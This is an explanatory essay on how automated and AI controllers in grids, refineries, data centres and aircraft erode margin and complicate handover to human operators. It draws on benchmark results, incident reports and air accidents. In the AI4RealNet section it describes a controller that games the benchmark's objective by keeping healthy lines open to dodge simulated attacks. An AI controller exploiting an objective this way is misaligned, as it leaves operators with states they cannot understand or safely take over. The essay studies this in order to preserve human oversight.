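Cloud companies publish detailed reports on their outages, and these include clear cases of efficient operation leaving a system exposed. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a framework for metastable failures, in which a service stays broken after the event that broke it has passed. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of how a service becomes vulnerable. A database can answer 300 requests per second. Its operator adds a cache, a store of ready answers that handles 90% of requests, and the service can now accept 3,000 per second because only 300 of them reach the database. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database. Huang and colleagues write that operators choose to run in vulnerable states like this all the time because it is much more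 efficient.

The overload can then sustain itself. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) simulates a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend any request that has gone four steps without an answer. The server soon catches up after a small surge in demand, but it never recovers from a larger one. At 35 requests per step, a queue of more than 140 takes over four steps to clear, so clients send every request at least twice. The server then receives about 60 requests per step even though real demand has returned to 30, and the queue keeps growing. If normal demand were 15, one retry per request would bring the load to only 30, and the queue would shrink. Even then, a large enough surge could cause several retries per request and overwhelm the server.

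Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one from inside Twitter. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade were metastable failures. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls metastability a rare cause of failure overall but a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages. In more than half of the 22 cases, engineers had to limit or turn away work as part of the recovery.

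One such failure occurred at AWS on 20 October 2025. Engineers had repaired a fault in a major database's address records by 2:25 a.m., but the system that manages AWS's physical servers, which depended on the database, did not recover. It holds a temporary lease on each server, and many leases had expired during the fault. It had so many to re-establish that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), there was "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. The engineers tried several remedies, then began throttling incoming work and restarting selected machines at 4:14, and the system had re-established the leases by 5:28.

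The software was conventional automation, and people recovered the system in about three hours. It had enough capacity to maintain its leases from day to day but not to rebuild them all at once, a shortage that normal operation would not have revealed. Power grids have a similar problem. Air-conditioner motors that stall during a voltage dip draw several times their usual current, which can hold the voltage down after the original fault has cleared. Margin measured in normal operation can therefore overstate the margin available during a recovery.

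Farahbakhsh and colleagues, however, trace these failures to components that destabilize one another as each tries to stabilize itself, so thin margin may not be the main cause. In their simulation, having the server handle original requests before retries can eliminate the failure without adding capacity or reducing demand. Engineers who want to keep the efficiency can therefore change the order of work instead of adding capacity.

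Engineers can also estimate how vulnerable a service is. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple service to show how to build a model that predicts when the service is vulnerable. Such models cover failures that somebody has thought of, and Bronson and colleagues described protection against unknown ones as an open problem. Charapko argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (2024) that avoiding vulnerable states altogether is sometimes impossible and sometimes too expensive.

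### How long grid agents wait before acting

For power grids, the most direct evidence comes from L2RPN agents. Many of them do nothing until the load on the most heavily loaded line passes a threshold. In the agents that van der Sar and colleagues surveyed, this threshold ranged from 0.6 to 1.0 of the line's limit and averaged 0.93. The average was higher for larger grids, at 0.96 for the 118-bus grid and 0.90 for the 14-substation grid. In the line-heating example, an outage at a loading of 0.93 would leave people three and a half minutes to respond, compared with 15 minutes at 0.80.

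The threshold is a trigger, not a target, so a grid may spend most of the day well below it. Designers set it high because unnecessary switching can destabilize a stable grid, and a high threshold means the agent doesn't have to learn when to do nothing.

Van der Sar and colleagues tested four thresholds on the 14-substation grid. For each setting, they trained five agents with a common reinforcement-learning method and ran them on scenarios of about four weeks that were not used in training. The first three columns of results come from runs without attacks. The last column is for agents trained and run against an opponent that cuts lines.

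| Threshold in training and use | Scenarios completed | Time steps with an overload | Different actions used | Share of scenario survived under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13.0% | 0.149% | 76.8 | 1.7% |
| 0.90 | 46.6% | 0.035% | 43.0 | 3.7% |
| 0.95 | 78.6% | 0.008% | 27.8 | 5.7% |
| 0.99 | 92.6% | 0.009% | 14.2 | 7.0% |

The grid did better when agents let lines get closer to their limit before acting. Other results from the same tests suggest that this was mainly because waiting prevented harmful switching. When agents trained at 0.80 could act only above 0.99, they completed 60.6% of scenarios instead of 13.0%. Agents trained at 0.99 but allowed to act from 0.80 survived for 17.8% of the time steps on average, less than the 20.9% for doing nothing. The table also shows that agents with the 0.80 threshold spent far more time with overloaded lines than those that waited until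 0.99.

Van der Sar and colleagues then combined the best design choices from all their experiments into a better agent. With a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.99, this agent acted a little earlier. It completed 96.3% of scenarios, compared with 94.0%, and had overloads in 0.003% of time steps, compared with 0.013%. This suggests that good AI control of a grid does not require running lines right up to the limit.

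Waiting to act is also less risky in the simulator than on a real grid. A moderately overloaded line stays in service for two or three five-minute steps, so an agent can let a line exceed its limit and then relieve the overload. An operator who must keep the grid N-1 secure has to hold reserve before anything fails.

The simulated attacks revealed little about the value of that reserve, because no agent completed a scenario under attack at any threshold. With the best setting in the table, the agent lasted only about two days out of four weeks. Van der Sar and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too harsh, since other researchers found that disabling certain lines leaves the grid almost inoperable. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether acting earlier would help with ordinary outages.

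Van der Sar and colleagues recorded how often lines were overloaded, but not how heavily loaded they were the rest of the time or how that compares with a grid under human control. The missing measurements matter most for takeover, because someone who takes over at a random moment would usually not do so during an overload.

### Line ratings that follow the weather

A fixed line rating assumes poor cooling, typically a hot day with little wind, so on most days the line could safely carry more. Weather-based ratings use measurements or forecasts to calculate how much more, and they are the best example of better information revealing existing margin. In CIGRE's example of a stronger wind, the rating rose by 60%. When the calculated rating falls below the fixed one, operators can see a danger that they would miss if they used only the fixed rating.

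The effect on takeover depends on how much of the extra capacity the optimizer uses. Suppose that wind has raised the capacity of the stylized line in the heating example to 1.6 times its fixed rating, and that the line's time constant is still 15 minutes.

| Current, relative to fixed rating | Temperature in the wind (°C) | Minutes to limit if the wind drops |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 63 | never exceeds it |
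| 1.2 | 74 | 10.4 |
| 1.5 | 93 | 1.4 |

In each of these cases, the wind has dropped but nothing has failed. Operators who need ten minutes to reduce the current would just manage it in time at 1.2 times the fixed rating. At 1.5 times, they could not do it in time, even though the line was within its weather-based rating until the wind dropped.

Operators also need access to the weather-based rating after a handover. If they lose it along with the AI controller, they have to go back to the fixed rating, and the line at 1.2 times that rating counts as 20% overloaded. They would have to cut its flow at once, perhaps by switching that causes trouble elsewhere, even though the line might not really be overloaded. An owner can avoid this fairly easily by keeping the rating system separate from the AI controller. It is much harder to restore the minutes of response time that operators lose when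 a line runs at 1.5 times its fixed rating.

### Comparing AI operation with people who already ran systems hard

People and markets used up margin long before AI controllers did. Italy was importing a lot of electricity on the night of its 2003 blackout. Managers filled the hospital that Cook and Rasmussen describe, and engineers choose to run their databases behind caches. There may be little margin left for an AI controller to remove when it takes over a system like these.

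AI operation is more likely to remove margin that nobody chose to keep than margin that someone set deliberately. A person who can't calculate the exact limit stops short of it, by more on some lines than on others. The resulting accidental margin protects against errors that nobody has modeled, but it also costs money and is often in the wrong place, so removing it looks like pure gain. An owner who never knew the margin was there won't notice that it has gone.

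Records from real sites could show to what extent AI controllers run systems closer to their limits. A grid company could compare line loadings before and after installing an AI controller, under similar weather and demand. A water company could do the same with chemical doses and treated water quality. In a data center, energy savings alone aren't enough evidence, because they could come from running more fans slowly or from letting the servers get hotter.

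Designers can also program the software to keep a reserve. Several L2RPN entries learn from an expert program that selects N-1 secure actions. Van der Sar and colleagues tried a simpler restriction, removing less robust actions to cut the list of possible actions from 133 to 73. A program that simulates every available action and picks the best one for the next step completed all the attack-free scenarios with the long list and 98% with the short one. The restriction affected learned agents much more. Their completion rate fell from 78.6% to 53.6%, though different training settings improved the result for the short list.

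Changing how the grid is connected can also add margin. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) describes this as a cheap and underused resource. It relies on remotely controlled circuit breakers that grids already have, many of which can withstand tens of thousands of operations, whereas changing the output of power plants often means paying their owners. Switching after an outage can also restore N-1 security.

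Whether people inherit that margin depends on when the switching happens. If the AI controller rearranges the grid before an outage and relieves a crowded line, the extra margin remains after a handover, but only as long as the operators keep the grid in an arrangement they did not choose. If the plan is to switch only after an outage, the grid can carry more power until then, but its safety depends on someone making the right switch in time, and after a handover that job falls to the operators.

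## Setpoints and configurations no operator chose

When an AI controller opens lines or splits substations, whoever takes over inherits an arrangement they did not choose. In the argument about takeover, they also don't understand it, which can mean either that they can't explain why the controller picked it or that they can't predict what will happen when they open a line or move a valve. People routinely run systems in states they neither chose nor could explain. Being unable to predict how the system will respond is more serious, because it can prevent a takeover even when people chose the state themselves and know why.

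### Unchosen, unexplained and unpredictable states

A state that nobody chose can be easy to understand. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to relieve overloads on a simulated grid of 14 substations. The agent did this by splitting substations, which means dividing a substation's equipment between two separate conductors called busbars. It could choose from 98 such changes, which combine into over 23 million possible configurations. It completed 965 of 1,000 test weeks, and in its best runs of those weeks it used only nine configurations, including the standard one with no substation split.

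In 601 of the weeks, the agent made two changes and finished with the same two substations split. No person chose that configuration, but an operator could describe it by listing the two lines and two consumers on the second busbars. Anyone with a power-flow program, which calculates the current on every line, could enter that list and test what a switching action would do.

A state can also be unexplained but predictable. Suppose dispatch software sets a power plant to 317 MW. The number depends on the prices hundreds of other plants have offered and on limits across the grid, and nobody in the control room could explain why it isn't 310. But the operators know that the plant can raise its output by 10 MW a minute up to 400 MW, which is what they need to run it.

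*Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003) describes the reverse case at an oil refinery. The refinery's cracking unit uses a hot catalyst to break crude oil into petrol and other fuels. When the temperature falls, a simple control loop opens a valve to admit more catalyst, which normally makes the reaction hotter. Then a faulty blower cut the air supply by half. The temperature fell, but with so little air, more catalyst would have cooled the unit further. The setpoint, or target temperature, was an ordinary one, and the operators knew what it was for. The official procedure was to set it abnormally low so that the loop would stop adding catalyst. Operators could handle the fault because somebody had already worked out how the plant and the loop would respond together.

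A new grid configuration can break a familiar rule in the same way. Suppose a city uses 300 MW. A power plant at the city's substation produces 200 MW, and lines A and B bring in 50 MW each. If line A is overloaded, raising the plant's output by 50 MW takes 25 MW off each line. Now suppose an AI controller has split the substation, with the city and line A on one busbar and the plant and line B on the other. Line A then carries the city's full 300 MW, and raising the plant's output by 50 MW only sends another 50 MW out over line B. An operator acting from habit may miss this, although the diagram shows it.

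Operators who can't predict how the system will respond to a change can sometimes find out by making a small one and watching. That takes time, and the system needs enough margin to tolerate a wrong guess. If either is missing, they need an action that is safe under every response they think possible, and there may not be one.

### Keeping lines open to avoid simulated attacks

Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 189 of 208 scenarios in the AI4RealNet challenge, the 2026 edition of L2RPN, with a controller whose configurations would puzzle most operators. When the grid is under stress, the controller lists possible actions, simulates the next ten minutes for each, and applies the one with the lowest predicted cost. Some of the actions come from a library of 907 ways to arrange individual substations.

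The controller succeeds partly because of the rule that keeps healthy lines disconnected to prevent simulated attacks. The opponent has 22 possible targets in three regions, and one disconnected target is enough to protect its region. In each region, the team chose the line whose removal would load the remaining lines the least on average. The controller disconnects these three lines whenever no line on the grid is above 95% of its limit. It doesn't simulate this action first, so it may disconnect a line when doing so is unsafe.

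In 764 further scenarios, the rule cut the number of attacks the controller faced from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of scenarios it completed from 679 to 706. The gain in completed scenarios was modest because, although 60 succeeded only with the rule, 33 others succeeded only without it.

In this benchmark, even reconnecting a line can be a mistake. A program that only reconnected lines completed 92 scenarios, compared with 152 for one that did nothing, and faced almost three times as many attacks. On a real grid, reconnecting a healthy line usually restores a spare path for power. Krame Kadurha and colleagues warn that an attacker able to target a different line could exploit the loss of redundancy under their rule.

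People designed this rule after studying how the benchmark worked; an AI didn't discover it. The team also tried learned components in three parts of the controller, and none brought a detectable improvement. But the result shows that an objective can reward a configuration for reasons unrelated to running a grid well. An agent trained on the same score would have the same incentive to leave lines open, though it might not learn to do so.

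Someone who took over this grid would find three lines out of service, though none had a fault or was under maintenance. The explanation is short but wouldn't help them, because it concerns the rules of the challenge. They would need to know whether each line could go back into service without overloading another, which they could find out by running a simulation.

To shortlist actions, the controller uses factors such as L, the share of a lost line's power that shifts to another line. Rearranging the grid changes these factors, but because of how the code read data from the challenge platform, they stayed at their values for the initial configuration. After a handover, an operator might make the same mistake by relying on memory of the standard grid. The controller still did well, probably because it checked its shortlisted actions with a full simulation of the grid in its current configuration.

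### What operators do when dispatch software fails

The strongest objection to worrying about states that no operator chose is that grid operators have worked with them for decades. In Texas, a conventional optimization program called security-constrained economic dispatch, rather than a person, chooses an output target for each power plant, normally every five minutes. Not every failure of the program is an emergency, so having targets that no person chose doesn't by itself make a grid impossible to take over.

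ERCOT's operating manual (2026) treats such a failure as manageable. Operators first try to run the program by hand. If it has produced no new solution for 425 seconds (just over seven minutes), emergency targets take effect automatically. A separate automatic system keeps correcting small mismatches between generation and demand, using plants that hold some output in reserve. If this reserve runs low, operators enter the total megawatts to add or remove, without having to work out a new target for every plant.

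If that automatic correction fails instead, the targets no longer reach the plants. The operators then pick a company whose plants can change output far enough and fast enough in the direction they expect demand to move. They order it to adjust its output to hold the grid's frequency steady. If the company runs short of capacity, the operators tell other companies to help. The procedure is much the same if both systems fail together.

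This works because demand changes little within a few minutes, so the last set of targets remains nearly right. While ERCOT was designing the arrangement, its *Emergency Basepoints Calculation and Deployment* (2006) proposed keeping the last targets in use until an operator changed them. The operators need to know whether total output is too high or too low and which plants can change their output, but not why one plant is at 317 MW and another at 90. The failure also doesn't change how the lines and substations are connected.

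Operators get regular practice at this, at least in California. The state's grid operator, CAISO, had 63 market disruptions in April 2026, mostly software failures, up from 27 in March, according to its *Section 9 Market Software Metrics* (2026). The software runs at five-minute, fifteen-minute and hourly intervals, about 12,000 times a month in total, so there was about one disruption for every 200 runs. Disruptions can cluster. CAISO reported that a software patch caused 21 of September 2025's 38 disruptions in a single day.

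A larger failure in Texas also ended without a blackout. One July, a technician mistakenly loaded test data into the live energy management system, which supports dispatch, among other functions. The system was down for 24 minutes and worked poorly for another 78, according to Dyer's *ERCOT operator error causes chaotic system crash*. ERCOT told power-scheduling companies to ignore the bad data and hold generation steady. A trader's employer complained of "pure chaos" in the market, but ERCOT said the grid had never been at risk.

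Keeping the last instruction is a poor remedy if that instruction was wrong. *Dispatched Reduction in Generation Output Causes Frequency Deviation*, a 2017 NERC lesson, describes how dispatch software cut generation because of inconsistent data and disturbed the grid's frequency. The remedies included blocking unusually large instructions and giving operators better manual controls. ERCOT's manual also has operators switch to the emergency targets themselves when input data is bad, without waiting for the program to stop.

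Freezing the setpoints is also a poor remedy if the plan depended on the next instruction, as when an optimizer overloads a line and is due to reduce the current a few minutes later. Experience with dispatch software is therefore reassuring only about AI controllers whose setpoints stay safe for a while when frozen. Swissgrid's autopilot, which buys extra or reduced output from power producers, probably fits that description better than an agent that keeps rearranging substations to relieve one overload after another.

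### Refinery operators and model predictive control

Oil refineries are a harder case because their software runs the plant close to many limits at once. Many use model predictive control, a method much older than today's learned controllers. It calculates a series of adjustments from a mathematical model of how the plant will respond, then repeats the calculation as new measurements arrive. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* describes a typical refinery controller that adjusts six to eight variables, mostly valves, to keep 20 to 30 others at their setpoints or within limits. The controller also accounts for two or three disturbances that it can measure but not control, such as the outside air temperature.

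A two-valve example shows why people find this hard to take over. Suppose that opening valve A by *a* percentage points and valve B by *b* points has these eventual effects, with temperature in degrees and pressure in arbitrary units:

change in temperature = −2*a* + *b*

change in pressure = *a* − 3*b*

The temperature is 5 degrees too high, and the pressure is exactly at its limit. Opening valve A by 2.5 points would fix the temperature but raise the pressure 2.5 units above its limit. Opening valve B alone would raise the temperature further. The operator has to open A by 3 points and B by 1 point, which lowers the temperature by 5 degrees and leaves the pressure unchanged. If they can't move both valves together, they have to open B first and let the temperature rise by another degree. The controller solves a version of this problem with far more variables, many of them near their limits.

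The multipliers in the two equations form a matrix, called a gain matrix, that shows how far each reading will move if someone changes a particular valve. Operators need this information to take over, but they may not be able to get it easily from the controller. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, analysed the work of operators who supervised such controllers. The existing displays spread tables of numbers over several pages, which did not effectively support monitoring, diagnosis or control.

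Their redesign put the whole controller on an overview display. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on the project show symbols that mark how close each variable is to its limits, whether a valve is fully open or closed, and whether the optimizer is trying to raise or lower a value. A what-if function lets operators try out a change before making it. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues concluded that good display design can make such a controller much simpler to operate and easier to understand. Some of the trouble operators have with software-chosen states therefore comes from how the software presents them. Guerlain's companion piece, *Human-Automation Interaction Strategies* (2002), recommends such methods but calls them "by no means foolproof".

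An optimizing controller can use up operating margin that a better display cannot restore. Krebsbach and Musliner visited more than five refineries and spent over a week formally observing operations. Operators typically switched the optimizing software off in abnormal situations, because it could not be partly engaged and suited only normal conditions. By then, the software had pushed the plant into the "corners" of its operating range, where one broken assumption could make conditions deteriorate quickly. The operator then had to begin the recovery near the bottom of that "cliff". Even minor incidents could require dozens or hundreds of corrective actions over several hours.

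This is almost the whole argument about takeover, made more than twenty years ago about conventional software. The evidence is anecdotal, as Krebsbach and Musliner acknowledge. They don't report how often operators failed to recover or how the plants would have fared under manual control. They were also presenting their own remedy, an automated assistant that would help operators through abnormal situations. In *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012), the systems integrator Richard McCormick agrees that predictive control removes the "safety cushion" that operators leave. He adds that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move each valve. Practice on a realistic simulator would help, but McCormick says most users could not afford one.

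However, operators switch these controllers off so often that a consultant has written advice on how to prevent it. Boder's *Switching off* lists ordinary reasons, such as poor models, missed training, or a preference for running the plant by hand, and assumes that operators can return to manual control after a major disturbance. If taking over were dangerous at every corner, operators probably wouldn't switch the software off so freely. But many of these handovers must happen when nothing has broken and operators can take their time, so they are weak evidence about the emergencies that Krebsbach and Musliner had in mind.

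The most common problem Boder describes is that operators gradually tighten the limits within which the controller may move each variable. At one refinery, they had tightened so many limits that the optimizer had nothing left to optimize. Boder attributes this to a lack of training and discipline. Tightening the limits may also be a crude way for operators to keep the plant in a range they know, at the owner's expense.

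### Turning a learned policy into rules

A predictive controller contains an explicit model that a display can show, but a reinforcement-learning agent's policy may be a neural network with many thousands of numerical weights, none of which means anything to an operator. One remedy is policy distillation, which trains a simpler model to copy the network's decisions.

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, did this for a 14-substation grid. They trained a neural network, the teacher, to choose among 219 switching actions. Then they ran it and recorded only the moments when at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each of these moments, they sampled three actions from the probabilities the teacher assigned. They used these examples to train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, with at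 most 100 possible endings. For comparison, they trained a random forest, which combines the answers of 100 larger trees.

All the controllers then ran the grid in 100 new scenarios of three weeks each.

| Controller | Size | Three-week scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | – | 3 |
| Neural network (teacher) | Two layers of 256 neurons | 37 |
| Decision tree | 199 nodes | 59 |
| Random forest | 190,628 nodes | 59 |

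The tree beat the network it was copying. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest this was because the network had not finished learning and sometimes picked a poor action at random, whereas the tree always picks the same action for the same input. The network also relied heavily on two actions, one at substation 8 and one at substation 3, so the tree had less to copy than 219 actions would suggest. Subramanian and colleagues' agent also worked mainly at substations 3 and 8, on a slightly different version of the same grid.

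People can read the decision tree. It first checks which busbar a particular piece of equipment is connected to, and one leaf, which covers almost 90% of the examples, always leads to the same action at substation 8. An engineer could check a rule like that, object to it or block it. On this small grid, at least, making the controller readable didn't reduce its performance.

The tree is not a reliable explanation of the neural network, however. It picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, although its choice was nearly always among the network's top three. The two also use different information: the network depends mostly on how heavily loaded the lines are, and the tree mostly on how the substations are arranged. The tree's rules are the actual reasons for an action only when the tree itself runs the grid. If operators use them to interpret a grid run by the network,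 they will expect the wrong action about one time in five, and sometimes the right action for the wrong reason.

The tree was readable, but it still briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit in one scenario that it completed. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend separate checks on its actions and a fallback to conservative operation in unfamiliar conditions. They also warn that rules based mainly on how substations are arranged may fail when the same arrangement occurs with different power flows.

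### Whether an explanation helps someone run the grid

After a handover, an operator needs to know how the grid will respond if they reconnect a busbar, or if a line trips in the next few minutes. A rule such as "if this equipment is on busbar 1, rearrange substation 8" can predict what the controller would have done next had it kept running, but not how the grid will respond.

An explanation is more useful if it names the problem that the action solved. In Subramanian and colleagues' test weeks, every overload in the standard configuration was on line 9. An operator who knows that the agent split substation 8 to relieve line 9 also knows which line to check before undoing the split. The operator still has to calculate how much current line 9 would now carry in the standard configuration, because demand may have changed since the agent acted.

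Explanations are probably most useful before a handover. If engineers can show that a controller uses only nine configurations, operators can study them in advance and prepare a plan for each. This is much harder on a larger grid. Software could analyse each of the 907 arrangements in the AI4RealNet controller's library, but the controller can combine arrangements at different substations, and no crew could learn all the combinations.

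Dmitruka and Freivalds's experiment included no operators, so it can't show whether readable rules help operators take over. A direct test would give two groups of operators the same rearranged grid, then give one group the controller's reasons and the other a simulator for trying out actions. The refinery work and the AI4RealNet controller's reliance on simulation suggest that the simulator would help more.

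That simulator would have to keep working when the AI controller failed. ERCOT's manual has a procedure for when the software that predicts the effects of outages stops working. Staff try to restore it for up to 15 minutes, and they must make sure someone has assessed the grid within 30 minutes of the last successful calculation. Half an hour may be soon enough on a grid with ample margin, but the stylized line at a loading of 0.90 would overheat long before that after an outage.

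## What happens at the moment of handover

ERCOT's staff can tell when the software that predicts the effects of outages stops working, so they know when their half hour begins. Operators may get no such signal when a controller is running out of ways to correct a growing fault, because the readings look normal as long as its corrections work. Once the controller reaches the limit of the corrections it can make, it may stay there while the system drifts, or it may disconnect. Either way, operators may first learn of the fault when the controller can no longer contain it.

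### A fault that stays hidden until the valve is fully open

Suppose a room of servers gives off 100 kW of heat, and a controller keeps the air at 25°C by adjusting a chilled-water valve. With the valve fully open, a clean cooling coil can remove 200 kW. Dirt building up on the coil lowers that maximum by 10 kW a day.

| Day | Maximum cooling (kW) | Valve opening | Air temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
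| 0 | 200 | 50% | 25°C |
| 5 | 150 | 67% | 25°C |
| 8 | 120 | 83% | 25°C |
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 25°C |
| 11 | 90 | 100% | rising |

The temperature shows nothing wrong for ten days, but an operator can see the fault coming by watching the valve. An alarm set to sound when the valve is 80% open would go off after seven and a half days, leaving two and a half days to clean the coil.

That alarm is easy to design because a single valve makes all the corrections. An AI controller might instead speed up some fans, cool the water a little more and move computing work to another room. Each adjustment could stay below its own alarm level until several reached their limits at about the same time.

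The hidden fault also makes a controller failure more dangerous. Suppose the controller crashes and the valve returns to its usual position, half open. This changes nothing on day 0, but on day 10 it leaves the cooling 50 kW short of the heat entering the room. If the room warms by 1°C for every 2 kWh, it reaches a 35°C limit in 24 minutes.

### Bumpless transfer

Control engineers have a standard remedy for the sudden change in the valve's position. A transfer of control is bumpless if the command to the equipment doesn't jump when one controller, or a person, takes over from another. A common type of controller calculates its command as

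valve opening = K × e + M

where e is the present temperature error, K sets how strongly the controller reacts to it, and M is a term that builds up from past errors. On day 10 the error is zero and the valve is at 100%. A fallback controller that last ran when the coil was clean would still have an M of 50%, so it would half close the valve. To prevent this, engineers make the waiting controller adjust M continually so that its own output matches the valve's actual position. It then starts with an M of 100%, and the valve doesn't move. Google and DeepMind also designed their cooling AI to transfer control smoothly to the ordinary controls.

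In the example, a bumpless transfer on day 10 gives operators about ten hours instead of 24 minutes, because the room warms only as more dirt collects. But the fallback controller starts with its valve already fully open, so it can't correct for further warming. Bumpless transfer keeps the command continuous only at the moment of handover. It doesn't ensure that the same command will be right five minutes later, or that a slower controller can hold a state that a faster one reached.

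When an AI controller that has reconfigured a grid stops, the circuit breakers stay as they are, so the transfer is bumpless without any special design. But the operators still have to work out how the reconfigured grid will respond to the next outage.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who monitor an automatic system instead of running it lose track of what it is doing, so they perform worse when they have to take over. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this the out-of-the-loop problem. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a slide from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, warns of the same problem with AI. It recommends showing people in real time what the AI is doing, testing people and AI together, and providing a safe fallback state.

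Even a well-informed operator who took over on day 10 would find the valve fully open. Being in the loop helps before the handover, because that operator would probably have had someone clean the coil on day 8.

Aircraft accidents offer the most detailed evidence of how these problems combine, because flight recorders record a handover second by second. The autopilots involved were conventional automation, not AI.

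### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The remaining engines pushed the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally correct this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers, the panels on the wings that control roll. It turned the control wheel further and further to the left, as the flight data in NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents.)

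| Time | Control wheel, turned to the left | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9°, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 23° | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | 64° right |

In the first 73 seconds of the table, the bank angle hardly changed while the autopilot turned the wheel as far as it could. The autopilot then held the wheel there for about another minute, without disconnecting, as the aircraft rolled the other way. The captain, watching the airspeed fall, then disconnected it to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud. The captain no longer knew which way up it was, and regained control only after it came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

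The crew could see the falling airspeed and, later, the growing bank on the attitude indicator. The wheel was the clearest early sign of trouble, but the captain wasn't holding it and didn't usually check it when scanning the instruments. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

The captain disconnected the autopilot 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the first loss of thrust, which the NTSB considered more than enough time. An alarm when the wheel reached 20° would have sounded about 100 seconds before the disconnection. The training manual told pilots to trim the rudder until the wheel was nearly centred before disconnecting. This would have transferred the correction to the rudder, which the autopilot couldn't use.

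For most of this time, a pilot could have controlled the aircraft better than the autopilot could. The incident is a clear case of hidden compensation, but it doesn't show that automation had put the aircraft in a state that people couldn't recover it from. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights that month, and those crews had continued safely.

The aircraft's altitude does resemble the thin margin in the argument about takeover. At 41,000 feet, the aircraft could cruise normally on four engines, but at its weight, its long-range cruising altitude on three was 37,000 feet. After losing an engine, it needed to descend. The autopilot held the altitude instead, and the aircraft lost speed. In grid terms, the aircraft was safe against the loss of an engine only if someone took the right corrective action in time.

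### American Eagle 4184

On 31 October 1994, an American Eagle ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, was circling in icing conditions, waiting to land at Chicago. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) describes how a ridge of ice formed on the wing behind the rubber boots that break ice off its front edge. The autopilot was holding the selected heading and rate of descent. The pilots knew there was ice and mentioned it twice in the last ten minutes, but they had no way to know that it could suddenly make them lose control of the ailerons.

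The crew had extended the wing flaps while circling, which lowered the nose. During the descent a warning sounded because the aircraft was too fast for that setting, so they made a routine change and retracted the flaps. The autopilot raised the nose to keep the same rate of descent, and the wing met the air at a steeper angle. When that angle passed 5°, the air began to separate from the wing near the right aileron and pulled the aileron out of position. The autopilot couldn't control the movement and disconnected. A quarter of a second later the ailerons were fully deflected, and the aircraft rolled 77° to the right. It hit the ground about 24 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 68 people on board.

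The autopilot did less hidden compensating here than on the China Airlines flight. The flight recorder showed two small increases in drag, probably from ice, 24 minutes and 6 minutes before the first roll. But the ailerons began to move only about half a second before the autopilot disconnected, so even a perfect display of the autopilot's corrections might have given almost no warning. The danger came from a threshold that the crew didn't know was close and the autopilot didn't detect.

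For at least the first few seconds, the pilots could recover by lowering the nose relative to the airflow, which brought the angle below 5° and restored their control of the ailerons. They had stopped the first roll and were bringing the wings back towards level when the angle rose above 5° again and the ailerons deflected a second time. The aircraft then rolled another one and a quarter times in nine seconds. A nose-up command prolonged the roll by keeping the angle too high, although pulling up feels like the obvious remedy in a dive. When the pilots eased that command, they regained control of the roll, but the aircraft was by then at about 6,000 feet and falling at 400 feet per second.

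When the ailerons first moved, the pilots would also have needed 60 pounds of force on the wheel to hold the wings level, according to the accident findings in NTSB (2022). Pilots whose hands are already on the wheel can feel such a force building or respond to it sooner. *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, an account by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that the agency later banned use of the autopilot when pilots could see signs of severe icing, because it might hide changes in how the aircraft handled. If the autopilot was already on, pilots had to grip the wheel firmly before disconnecting the autopilot. This is a manual form of bumpless transfer, in which the pilot's hands take up the load before the autopilot releases it.

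The investigators disagreed about how far the crew could have prevented the accident. In its revised statement of the cause, the NTSB said that the aircraft was susceptible to this loss of control and that the crew was unable to recover. The French investigators put more weight on crew procedures, including the use of flaps while circling. Both positions are consistent with the view that a better-informed crew could have kept the aircraft out of danger, but that this crew had very little chance of saving it once the autopilot disconnected.

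### Air France 447

On the Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, by contrast, the aircraft was flying normally when its autopilot disconnected. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet and about 80% of the speed of sound when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, making the readings unreliable. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, followed by the automatic engine control. The flight control system also switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres.

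The autopilot hadn't been compensating for a growing problem, and holding roughly the same nose angle and engine power would have kept the aircraft flying. But the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed until its wings stalled. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The stall warning later sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

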